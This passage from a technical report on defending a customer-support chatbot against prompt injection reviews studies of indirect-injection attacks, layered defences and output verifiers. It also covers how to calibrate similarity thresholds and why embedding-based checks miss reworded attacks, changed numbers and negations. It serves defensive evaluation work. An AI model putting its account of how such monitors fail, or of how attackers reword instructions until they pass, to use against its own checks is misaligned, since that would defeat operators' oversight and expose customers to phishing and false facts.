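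The drift check's false alarms may be missing from these rates, because the definition covers questions that a layer blocks or sanitises, and the drift check escalates them instead. The team used benign pairs to set the 0.40 threshold but doesn't report how many of them exceeded it. The benign test questions came from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset, which the team filtered by keyword for relevance to customer support. A real shop's customers might ask different things and get more varied answers.

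The attacks may be unrepresentative too. Some came from BIPIA, a public benchmark of indirect injections, and the team trained the input-screening classifier on 80% of the full collection of attacks and tested it on another 10%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that PIGuard, a public detector, catches nearly every injection in BIPIA but, at the same false-alarm rate, misses almost every injected tool output in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents. Ahmed and colleagues also paraphrased each attack twice and don't mention keeping the versions together when they split the data, so the classifier may have trained on near-copies of test attacks. These problems matter most for input screening, because output auditing learns less from the training data. However, the team acknowledges that the auditing thresholds were set on data from the same distribution as the test set and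 could be wrong for a real deployment.

### A verifier that looks for odd behaviour

Ramakrishnan and Balaji's test is closer to the lamp shop's problem in one respect, because every attack arrives in retrieved content. They wrote 200 attack templates and expanded them into 847 cases. They tested seven models, all from 2023, though they describe them as state of the art: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B.

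They do compare embeddings with a reference set, though only to filter the retrieved passages. Each passage p gets an anomaly score:

score(p) = α · d_min(e_p, R) − β · d_min(e_p, A)

Here e_p is the passage's embedding, R is a set of embeddings of benign passages, and A is a smaller set of known attack patterns. The function d_min gives the cosine distance to the nearest member of a set, and α and β are weights. A passage scores high if it is far from every benign passage in R and close to a known attack in A. The first half of the formula is almost the reverse of the lamp shop's sentence score, since the neighbour at the smallest distance is also the one with the highest similarity.

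Together with a search for suspicious keywords, this filter reduced the attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. It cut the success of basic attacks by 78% and of the most sophisticated ones by 42%. Ramakrishnan and Balaji say it struggles with attacks whose meaning resembles benign content, which is also a weakness of the lamp shop's check.

Their second layer marks the start and end of each retrieved document and warns the model that documents may contain attacks. This brought the rate down to 23.4%. The last layer, response verification, has two parts. One compares the response's length, sentiment and type of content with what the question would normally produce. The other is a small classifier trained to recognise adversarial output from signs such as disclosed information, an unexpected structure, or language that doesn't fit the question. If either part flags a response, the program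 removes the offending segment or rejects the whole response. Neither part checks the response against a knowledge base, so a fluent answer with the wrong return period could pass both.

Verification reduced the attack success rate from 23.4% to 8.7%:

| Type of attack | Before verification | After verification | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 22.8% | 7.3% | 68% |
| Context manipulation | 19.4% | 9.2% | 53% |
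| Instruction override | 25.1% | 10.8% | 57% |
| Data exfiltration | 21.5% | 8.1% | 62% |
| Cross-context contamination | 28.3% | 8.1% | 71% |
| All types | 23.4% | 8.7% | 63% |

The smallest reduction was for context manipulation, in which the attacker uses subtle framing, without an explicit order, to change how the model understands its role. A verifier that looks for odd behaviour would be expected to have trouble with this, since a subtly misled model may not behave oddly. The overall reduction of 63% is close to the 64% that Ahmed and colleagues' output auditing achieved on top of their other layers. This is probably a coincidence, because the two layers work very differently and the attacks have little in common.

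Ramakrishnan and Balaji never ran the verifier by itself, so its own false positive rate is unknown. The rate for their whole system fell from 8.2% with filtering to 6.4% when they added the prompt changes and 5.7% when they added verification. They suggest that verification can clear benign content that an overly aggressive filter has flagged, because it looks at what the model actually did. This could be right if the filter only marks passages and leaves the decision to the verifier. It doesn't explain the earlier fall to 6.4%, which came from the prompt changes, which don't flag anything.

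The paper also seems to have been written in haste. Its introduction gives attack mitigation as 89.4%, but its results section gives 88.1%, and the acknowledgements contain a placeholder instead of the funder's name. Without an independent replication, the 63% is a rough indication at best.

### Speed, and the age of the models

Both output checks are fast. Ahmed and colleagues' whole output layer, including the drift check, took a median of 29.2 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card handling one request at a time. Ramakrishnan and Balaji's verifier took 45 milliseconds, while GPT-4 took an average of 3.2 seconds to write a response. The added delay is therefore unlikely to stop an operator from using checks like these.

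Some of the timings may be unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues give a 95th-percentile delay of 97.4 milliseconds for their full defence, but they got this by adding the 95th percentiles of its parts. The parts are unlikely to all be slow on the same request, so the true figure is probably lower. They also report a median of 11.3 milliseconds for all the output rules together, which seems too short to include Llama Guard 2, a model with 8 billion parameters. The drift check took 17.9 milliseconds, even though it uses a much smaller embedding model.

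The attack success rates are best treated as historical, because all ten model versions date from 2024 or earlier. Both teams also used fixed attacks and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better. An undefended success rate above 70% is far higher than the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured with injections from real web pages, but most of those injections were crude, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are safer. In Deep and colleagues' test without any defence, GPT-5.4 had a leak rate of 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 23%. Each model wrote the attacks against itself, so the difference could reflect skill at attacking as much as weakness in defence.

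Deep and colleagues ran their output-filter experiments only on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with its safety filters off. No published study appears to have measured what an output check adds on a model released in 2026.

### The closest thing to a direct test

A direct test of the lamp shop's check would run it on hijacked and legitimate responses, using a vetted reference set, and report how many of each it flags. Some recent defences against indirect injection act before the model writes a response. *MINE* (2026), for example, keeps only the parts of the retrieved text most relevant to the question.

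Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, comes closest. The experiment uses 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia articles, and poisoned documents from an earlier study. For each question it works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B summarises ten different combinations of five valid documents.
2. An embedding model embeds the ten summaries, and a program computes their centre and each summary's distance from it.
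3. Levi replaces one or more of the five documents with poisoned ones, and the model writes a new summary.
4. A statistical test for outliers flags the new summary if its distance from the centre is unusual compared with the other ten.

This resembles the option of comparing a response with a second answer written from trusted passages. It flagged 1,972 of 2,496 poisoned cases (79%) when the model summarised the documents, and 1,988 when the model answered the question instead.

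The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The poisoned documents contained false facts, not instructions. Levi counted a detection whether or not the poison had changed the model's answer, so 79% isn't a detection rate for hijacked responses. A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its own words, flagged 2,010 cases, including every case that the embeddings flagged. That total is the same for summaries and for answers, which is surprising because the two sets of text were generated separately.

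Levi didn't measure false positives and leaves them to future work. The false positive rate could be high, because the ten reference summaries helped determine the centre and so tend to lie closer to it than a new clean summary would. If clean summaries scatter independently around a common average, the expected squared distance from the centre is 0.9 times their variance for one of the ten and 1.1 times for a new one. A new clean summary would therefore lie about 11% further out, since √(1.1/0.9) ≈ 1.11. With ten references, the standard version of this test flags anything more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the average distance. If the standard deviation were 5% of that average, a typical new clean summary would fall almost exactly at the threshold.

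Engineers already use the basic mechanism for other purposes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a system that embeds each response and rejects it if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.5. This check is meant to stop invented or off-topic answers, and it does not use a separate vetted set.

Some evidence also suggests that checks raise false alarms when the reference text is incomplete, as any shop's help articles will be. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) took 20 responses to questions that the supplied text only partly covered, and scored them with RAGAS, an open-source tool whose faithfulness score measures how well a response stays within its source text. All 20 scored below perfect, including 5 that the author had judged clean, and no threshold separated the clean responses from the others. RAGAS lowered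 scores for advice, arithmetic on figures from the text, and even "I don't have that information". The sample is small, and RAGAS uses a language model instead of cosine similarity, but much the same kinds of sentence caused trouble for the lamp shop.

A narrower check can do much better. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes a Bengali farming advice system, reports a test of a verifier that checks only dosages. The developers inserted 118 wrong dosages into 38 answers they had already verified. The verifier removed 114 of the errors and rejected none of the 38 original answers, although with so few answers the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 8%. A wrong dosage is the same kind of error as the lamp shop's 14-day return period, which the similarity score missed.

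## Choosing the threshold: a calibration test on four datasets

The lamp shop's threshold of 0.60 was invented along with its scores. To choose a real one, the shop needs scores for responses that staff have already labelled as legitimate or hijacked. Suppose they have 19 of each:

- Legitimate: 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.73, 0.74, 0.76, 0.77, 0.79, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.91
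- Hijacked: 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.43, 0.46, 0.48, 0.51, 0.54, 0.57, 0.63, 0.69, 0.78, 0.81

A higher threshold catches more hijacks but causes more false alarms:

| Threshold | Hijacked responses flagged | Legitimate responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 (63%) | 0 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 15 (79%) | 2 (11%) |
| 0.70 | 17 (89%) | 6 (32%) |
| 0.80 | 18 (95%) | 13 (68%) |

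The hijacked response at 0.81 scores higher than 14 of the 19 legitimate ones, so any threshold that catches it also flags those 14, and the shop would need a better scoring method to avoid this.

Detectors that score prompts have the same trade-off. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular detector, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. Moving the threshold to reduce false positives to 1% cut detection to 12.8%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained. No threshold met both of their targets, an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on legitimate prompts about security topics. One detector gave about a third of their difficult legitimate prompts an attack probability of 0.9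 or more, so a small adjustment would not have helped.

### Defaults, percentiles and costs

The easiest option is to keep a default threshold. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples, most of them indirect injections. At the default threshold of 0.5, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed more than 90% of attacks, a commercial model called Jev missed 65%, and GPT-5.5 as a judge missed 17%. Default thresholds for cosine similarity, including those that ship with software, are probably even less reliable, because unrelated sentences typically get very different scores from different embedding models.

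Another option is to set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on known-good responses. If the shop can tolerate flagging 1% of legitimate responses, it sets the threshold so that 1% of its known-good responses score below it. This requires no examples of attacks, only ordinary responses, which any working chatbot produces in large numbers. But it controls only the rate of false alarms. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three injection detectors at the 99th percentile of their scores on benign prompts, then left them fixed while testing other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors were not close to catching the attacks they missed, which they gave an average attack probability of 1% or less.

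An operator who can put a price on mistakes can look for the threshold with the lowest expected cost per response:

cost = π × (1 − D) × c_miss + (1 − π) × F × c_alarm

Here π is the share of responses that are hijacked, D is the detection rate, F is the false positive rate, and c_miss and c_alarm are the costs of a missed hijack and a false alarm. Lan and colleagues use illustrative costs of 100 for a miss, 1 for a wrongly blocked input, and 0.5 for a review. If the lamp shop reviews every flagged response, a false alarm costs it 0.5. With 1 hijack per 1,000 responses, a threshold of 0.50 costs about 37 per 1,000 responses, 0.60 costs 74, and 0.70 costs 168, which is worse than no check (100). With 1 hijack per 100 responses, 0.60 and 0.70 are about equally good, and 0.50 costs 40% more. The best threshold therefore depends on how common hijacks are, which the shop is unlikely to know.

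The shop can also use these costs to decide when to review a response and when to block it, if it can estimate the probability p that the response is hijacked. Letting the response through has an expected cost of 100p, reviewing it costs 0.5, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The shop should therefore pass responses with p below 0.5%, block those above 50%, and review the rest. A similarity of 0.60 isn't a probability, so the shop would first have to use labelled examples to estimate how often responses with that score are hijacked.

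This rule also assumes that reviewers don't make mistakes. Lan and colleagues sent uncertain inputs to GPT-5.5 for review, using a setting that almost never missed an attack. To reduce the overall miss rate to 1%, they had to send it more than 91.8% of inputs, and the combined system then wrongly flagged 41–46% of benign ones. At that setting, the reviewer had flagged 98.6% of benign inputs during calibration, so it barely distinguished them from attacks.

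### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses the ranks of labelled scores to limit one kind of error. Suppose the shop wants to miss at most 10% of hijacked responses:

1. Call the target miss rate α, here 0.10, and the number of hijacked examples n, here 19.
2. Sort the hijacked scores from highest to lowest: 0.81, 0.78, 0.69 and so on.
3. Calculate α × (n + 1), which is 0.10 × 20 = 2.
4. Take the second score on the list, 0.78, and flag every response that scores 0.78 or lower.

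This works because a new hijacked response from the same source as the 19 old ones is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks. It gets past the check only if it ranks in the top two, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of happening. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, but it does assume that the new response is like the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability.

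The 10% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 19 examples the shop might have collected. For any particular set, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 23%. With 600 examples and a target of 5%, the range narrows to roughly 3.6–6.5%.

The method puts no limit on false alarms, so a check that flagged every response would meet the target. In this example, the threshold of 0.78 flags 12 of the 19 legitimate responses.

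Sinha uses this version of the method, but the formula in *The Semantic Illusion* rounds α × (n + 1) up when it isn't a whole number, which allows slightly too many misses. With 24 examples and a 10% target, it rounds 2.5 up to 3, and the expected miss rate is 3/25, or 12%. Rounding down would give 8%. The error is negligible with the roughly 600 examples Sinha used for the larger datasets.

The shop can also calibrate on legitimate responses, which limits false alarms instead of misses. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, do this for phishing emails. In the lamp shop's terms, their method calculates

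p(r) = (1 + number of legitimate scores at or below score(r)) / (n + 1)

and flags the response r if p(r) is at most α. This p is a rank, not the probability of a hijack. The phishing response scored 0.46, lower than all 19 legitimate responses, so its p is 1/20 = 0.05, and a 10% limit flags it. A response at 0.55 has a p of 2/20 and just gets flagged, while one at 0.58 has a p of 3/20 and passes. The threshold is therefore 0.58, which catches 15 of the 19 hijacked responses. Since p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), a 1% limit requires at least 99 legitimate examples. With fewer, the check would never flag anything.

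Bista and colleagues calibrated three classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a limit of 1% on false positives. When they tuned a threshold on validation data, as is usual, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Claude gave only 11 different scores across all the emails, so there were few possible thresholds. GPT-4o gave 10, and its detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced finer scores and a detection rate of 73.2%. Cosine similarity scores aren't this coarse, but a language model's might be if a shop asked it to rate each response from 0 to 1.

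An operator with several scores can use a similar method. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calculates a p-value for each score from known-good examples, then combines the p-values in a way that still limits the false alarm rate.

For prompt injection, calibrating on legitimate responses seems safer. Future legitimate responses will probably resemble current ones, at least until something about the chatbot changes. But attackers have good reason to choose attacks unlike the shop's examples, so a guarantee of missing at most 10% of hijacks would apply only to attackers who behaved like the earlier ones.

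### Sinha's test

Sinha calibrated the threshold on hallucinated responses, aiming to catch 95% of them. These responses made claims that the retrieved documents didn't support, but they weren't the results of an attack. The main score is the average of three scores: the cosine and entailment scores described earlier, each subtracted from 1, and the share of the response's content words that have no close match in the documents. High scores are suspicious, the reverse of the lamp shop's scale.

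| Dataset | Bad responses | Detection rate | False positive rate | Mean score, bad | Mean score, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% | 0.493 | 0.110 |
| HaluEval | Plausible errors from ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% | 0.332 | 0.302 |
| RAGTruth | Errors from several language models | 94.5% | 87.7% | not reported | not reported |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% | 0.162 | 0.066 |

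The method met its target on Natural Questions and came within about half a percentage point of it on HaluEval and RAGTruth, but the result was usable only on Natural Questions. The swapped answers came from questions on the same broad topic but still scored far from the correct ones.

On HaluEval, the check flagged every correct response and about 95% of the hallucinated ones, so every response it passed was a hallucination. This is worse than flagging responses at random, which would flag both kinds at the same rate. With a lower target, the check detected 80.6% of hallucinated responses but still flagged 90.2% of correct ones. Hallucinated responses were slightly further from the documents on average, but the closest responses were also hallucinated. One possible cause is length, since a correct answer that is only a name or a date can't resemble a whole document very closely.

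Most of these results use the combined score. Sinha tested cosine similarity by itself only on HaluEval, where it also had a 100% false positive rate. A larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better.

The 95% target makes the score look slightly less useful than it is. If the HaluEval scores followed bell curves with the means and spreads that Sinha reports, a threshold that flagged 5% of correct responses would catch about 12% of hallucinated ones. This rough estimate suggests that the score contains a little information, but that no threshold would make it a good check.

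Results on the smaller datasets are less precise. RAGTruth's false positive rate comes from 65 faithful responses, and Sinha gives it a 95% confidence interval of 77–95%. WikiBio has only 238 texts, and 92% of them contain hallucinations, which leaves at most about 19 faithful ones to test. With 19 texts, a measured false positive rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Sinha also reports calibrating on 595–629 hallucinated examples per dataset, which can't be right for WikiBio's 238 texts.

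Hallucinated responses have the higher mean score in both WikiBio and HaluEval, as the method intends, so the table doesn't support Sinha's claim that the two datasets' scores run in opposite directions. The gap between the means is 0.096 on WikiBio but only 0.030 on HaluEval. Sinha uses the supposed reversal to argue that GPT-3 strayed from its sources while ChatGPT made errors that stayed close to them. The larger gap on WikiBio supports this argument well enough without a reversal. So does a manual review of 30 examples from each dataset, in which 73% of the WikiBio hallucinations invented facts and 87% of the HaluEval ones were subtle rewordings or inferences. Sinha suggests that embedding checks will get worse as models improve, but two datasets that also differ in task and construction can't establish a trend.

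The paper's figures for overlap between good and bad scores are also hard to interpret. Sinha attributes the failure on HaluEval to an overlap of 28%, but two bell curves with the reported means and spreads would overlap by about 90%. WikiBio has a reported overlap of 68%, yet its false positive rate is lower than HaluEval's.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, did much better on HaluEval. Sinha gave it the document and the response and asked whether the response was faithful. Its false positive rate was 7%, with a confidence interval of 3–14%, but it caught only 67% of hallucinations, well short of the 95% target for the other methods. Sinha estimated that the combined score would have a false positive rate of about 78% at the same detection rate. Sinha also estimated that the judge costs about $0.10 per 1,000 queries, or $10 a day for a chatbot that gives 100,000 responses.

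### What this suggests about injection

A crude hijack resembles a swapped answer. If an injected instruction replaces the lamp shop's answer with an advertisement for a trading app, the response will probably be even further from the trusted passages than an answer to another question on the same topic. A well-calibrated threshold should catch most such responses with few false alarms.

A plausible false fact, such as the 14-day return period, resembles a HaluEval error. If Sinha's results also hold for attacks that insert such facts, a threshold low enough to avoid flagging legitimate responses would miss most of the attacks, and one high enough to catch them would flag nearly every response.

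The phishing response falls between these cases, since four of its sentences are correct and the fifth is foreign. Sinha's cosine score covers the whole response, so it would have the dilution problem described earlier. Scoring each sentence separately should help, but Sinha didn't test sentence-level cosine similarity, and the Natural Questions result comes from answers that were entirely wrong.

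These results may not fully carry over to attacks. Sinha's study treated the retrieved documents as the truth, whereas the lamp shop checks responses against a separate vetted set. Hallucinations are also accidental, but an attacker who can query the chatbot can keep rewording an instruction until the response passes. On the other hand, many attackers need the response to contain a link or a phone number, which ordinary code can find without embeddings.

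### How many alarms are real

When hijacks are rare, most alarms are false, as an earlier example showed. The exact share of real ones is:

share real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

For an example with published rates, Ahmed and colleagues mark an operating point for their output auditing at 70.2% detection and 6.7% false positives (their results table gives 61.4% detection). If the lamp shop's check performed this well on 100,000 responses, and attackers had hijacked 1 in 1,000 of them, about 70 alarms would be real and 6,690 false. The share changes with the hijack rate:

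| Hijacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 702 | 6,633 | 9.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 6,693 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 6,699 | 0.1% |

If the shop handles 100,000 responses a day and each review takes one minute, staff would need about 113 hours a day to review all the alarms. Even if the check caught every hijack, only 1.5% of alarms would be real when 1 in 1,000 responses is hijacked. To make half the alarms real at 70.2% detection, the shop would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%, roughly a hundredth of the published rate.

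A check can be worth running even when most of its alarms are false. With Lan and colleagues' illustrative costs, reviewing all 6,763 flagged responses costs about 3,380 and the 30 missed hijacks cost 2,980, for a total of about 6,360. With no check, the 100 hijacks would cost 10,000. The check stops paying for itself when hijacks are rarer than about 1 in 2,100, and the real rate for a small shop may well be lower.

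*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applies the same formula to detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. One detector ranked a random attack above a random normal session 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were real varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the normal sessions were difficult. The lamp shop's test questions should therefore produce refusals, date calculations and other awkward responses as often as real traffic does.

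Operators can raise the share of alarms that are real by checking only some responses. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. It also advises reporting results for a range of attack rates, because the true rate is rarely known. The lamp shop could check only responses that contain a link, a phone number or a request for payment details. If 5% of legitimate responses and all hijacked ones contain one of these, and the error rates stay the same, false alarms fall from about 6,690 to 335 and the share of alarms that are real rises to 17%. The shop would then need another way to catch false facts and leaks.

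### When the calibration stops fitting

A threshold that meets its target on calibration data can miss it on new data. Zhou and colleagues allowed their web page filter to quarantine at most 0.5% of clean pages. Their threshold quarantined 0.498% of clean pages in the calibration data, but 0.59%, 0.62% or 0.65% in the test data, depending on the search method. They can't tell how much of the increase came from chance and how much from differences between the two sets of data, and they state that their rule offers no guarantee on new samples. The filter screens pages rather than responses, but the same overshoot in a check on 100,000 responses a day would cause up to 150 more false alarms a day than planned.

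Conformal calibration doesn't solve this, because its limit on the false positive rate, α, holds only while new responses resemble the old ones. Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new legitimate data differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event), the rate can be as high as α + ε. With a 1% limit and an ε of 3%, up to 4% of legitimate emails could raise an alarm.

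Calibrated thresholds become less reliable as the data changes more. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that when calibrated thresholds were moved between datasets for tasks such as question answering and data extraction, the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers, even with methods that adjust the threshold along the way. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which concerns checks on tool calls, violations under a fixed threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7% as the detector's scores gradually became noisier, exceeding the 2% limit. In a related test with attacks that didn't repeat text word for word, a fixed threshold averaged 4.8% violations, while a recalibrated method stayed below 0.1%.

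For the lamp shop, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Collect about 2,000 legitimate responses from real traffic, including ones that the check flagged and staff cleared. Leaving those out would make legitimate responses look more uniform than they are.
2. Have staff read the lowest-scoring responses before using them. If 1 in 1,000 responses is hijacked, about two hijacks will be hiding among the 2,000, and counting them as legitimate would lower the threshold.
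3. Run test attacks with each outcome the shop cares about, such as phishing, false facts and leaks, and record the detection rate for each separately. An average would hide a type of attack that the check never catches.
4. Set the false positive limit according to how many responses staff can review. If they can manage 200 out of 100,000 a day, the limit is 0.2%, which requires at least 499 legitimate examples.
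5. Calculate the threshold by the conformal method and measure both rates on later responses that played no part in setting it. If detection is too low, improve the score or add another check instead of raising the threshold.
6. Count alarms every day and have staff label a random sample of the responses that passed. With 200 expected alarms, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 240, so a higher count suggests that the traffic or the chatbot has changed, or that an attack is under way.

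Labelling takes most of the effort, and the shop will still need to do it after launch. Ahmed and colleagues consider badly fitting thresholds the most likely cause of extra false positives in production, and they note that recalibration requires enough labelled production data.

Some changes call for a new threshold immediately:

| Change | Effect on the old threshold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
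| New embedding model | Scores may move to a different range, so the old number means nothing | Embed the trusted passages again and rescore the saved responses |
| Passages added | Scores can only rise, so the check may miss more hijacks | Rescore the saved responses and test attacks |
| Passages removed | Scores can only fall, so false alarms may increase | Rescore, and discard saved responses that are no longer correct |
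| New chatbot model | The model may phrase correct answers differently | Collect new legitimate responses and rerun the test attacks |

Bista and colleagues recommend that after any update to the scorer, the operator freeze the new version, collect a fresh set of legitimate examples, score them, calculate the new threshold, and only then deploy, strictly in that order. Using the old threshold for the first few weeks while new data accumulates would break this order. The shop could instead keep the old version running for customers and score the new version's answers to the same questions in the background until it has enough of them.

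## An audit of similarity thresholds: why opposite statements can score alike

Recalibrating a threshold helps only if hijacked responses tend to score lower than legitimate ones. A response that copies a trusted passage and changes one word can score higher than a legitimate answer that is worded differently. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an August 2026 audit by Scott Frias, examines this problem in software that compares two texts by cosine similarity and decides using a fixed threshold. Frias tested rewritten instructions, not hijacked chatbot responses, so the audit is indirect evidence about the lamp shop's check.

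### Thresholds that ship with software

Some text-comparison software comes with a preset similarity threshold. LlamaIndex and LangChain are toolkits for building applications on language models. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* compares an answer with a reference answer and by default passes it at 0.80. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* treats two documents as redundant at 0.95 and drops one. GPTCache stores a model's answers for reuse and uses 0.80 to decide whether one fits a new question. Frias opened 11 candidates from a keyword search and found that 9 were real checks of this kind, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

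LlamaIndex's documentation includes an example of this weakness. "The sky is yellow" has a similarity of 0.918 to "The sky is blue", so it passes. In another example, "The sky is typically blue" scores only 0.875 against a longer, correct explanation of the sky's colour. The two examples use different settings, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the wrong answer would pass the default threshold in either case. The documentation warns that a high score doesn't mean the answer is correct.

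### Why a reversal keeps most of the words

Changing a word or two can reverse a sentence's meaning, but paraphrasing it usually means replacing most of the words. Frias measures word overlap between two texts with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

Changing 30 to 14 in the lamp shop's sentence "You can return a lamp within 30 days of delivery" leaves nine shared words out of 11, an overlap of 0.82. The faithful restatement "Customers have 30 days after a lamp arrives to send it back" shares only four words out of 18, an overlap of 0.22. In Frias's texts, the average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

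Word overlap is a confounder, a second difference that varies along with the one a test is supposed to measure. If all the reversals in a test set share most of their words with the original and all the restatements share few, a tester can't tell whether a gap in similarity scores comes from the meaning or the wording.

To separate the two, Frias wrote four variants of each original sentence. The lamp shop's version might look like this:

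| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "You may return a lamp within 30 days of delivery." | "Customers have 30 days after a lamp arrives to send it back." |
| Opposite decision | "You cannot return a lamp within 30 days of delivery." | "Once it has arrived, we never take it back." |

Comparing the rows within one column shows the effect of meaning at roughly constant overlap. Frias used 10 originals for each of two tasks, for a total of 80 pairs. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses were the same and whether a constraint survived a rewrite. Frias scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven embedding models.

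The results use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random pair with the same decision scores higher than a random pair with opposite decisions. A value of 1 means every same-decision pair scores higher than every opposite-decision pair, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 is chance.

Frias first simulated an unbalanced test by keeping only the high-overlap reversals and the low-overlap restatements. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.04. On all the pairs, with overlap held constant, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.815. The unbalanced test therefore makes embeddings seem to measure meaning backwards, when some detect it moderately well and others hardly at all.

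Frias was misled twice while looking for this problem. In one comparison, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases, and Frias briefly treated this as a main finding. But the reversals also overlapped far more with the original sentences than the restatements did. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

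An unbalanced test may predict fairly well how a plain threshold will perform on real text, because real text has the same imbalance. But it is a misleading measure of what an embedding model can distinguish.

### What the deployed guard missed

Frias also audited the production system's guard mentioned earlier, which has a cosine distance cut-off of 0.40. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60, the same threshold the lamp shop uses.

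Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. The lowest similarity was 0.832, so no rewrite came near the threshold. One rewrite changed the instruction for participants who report chest tightness from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, which scored from 0.869 to 0.993. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this. The rewrites came from two collections, and even the best threshold for each, chosen using the test answers, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.573 on the first and 0.550 on the second.

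Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings, but other changes were harder for this guard. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of change in each collection:

| Change | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

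A value near 0 means the altered instructions almost always scored higher than the faithful ones. Each row is based on a handful of examples, so the exact values mean little, but the order is similar in both collections.

Other thresholds did little better on the balanced pairs. Frias tried five that appear in software or vendor advice: 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Across all nine configurations and both tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. At its default setting, LlamaIndex's evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Frias read the test suites of four such components and found no case that paired texts with shared wording but opposite decisions. This may explain why developers hadn't noticed the problem.

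### What the strongest models could do

Two embedding models, bge and mxbai, separated high-overlap reversals from high-overlap paraphrases reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. Embeddings can therefore contain the information the guard needs, although the guard's own model was close to chance.

A single threshold loses much of this information. The best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by a median of 0.26, and using one threshold for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15.

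The audit is small, with 10 pairs per task in each cell of the two-by-two design, so even the highest AUROC, 0.90, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. One person labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. AI agents rather than independent researchers reviewed the main claims. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The guard's failure is harder to attribute to the sample size, because every altered instruction scored more than 0.2 above the guard's threshold.

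### A trusted policy with one word changed

For the lamp shop, the audit suggests that the most dangerous hijacked responses may be those that copy a trusted policy almost word for word but change a number, a negation or an obligation.

Many embedding models handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an answer with a 20% stake is right and one with a 5% stake is wrong. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and 52.5% of the time when the numbers had two digits, as return periods often do. Applying a condition such as "over 15%" is harder than noticing that 14 isn't 30, but the lamp shop would still need to set a threshold between two nearly identical scores.

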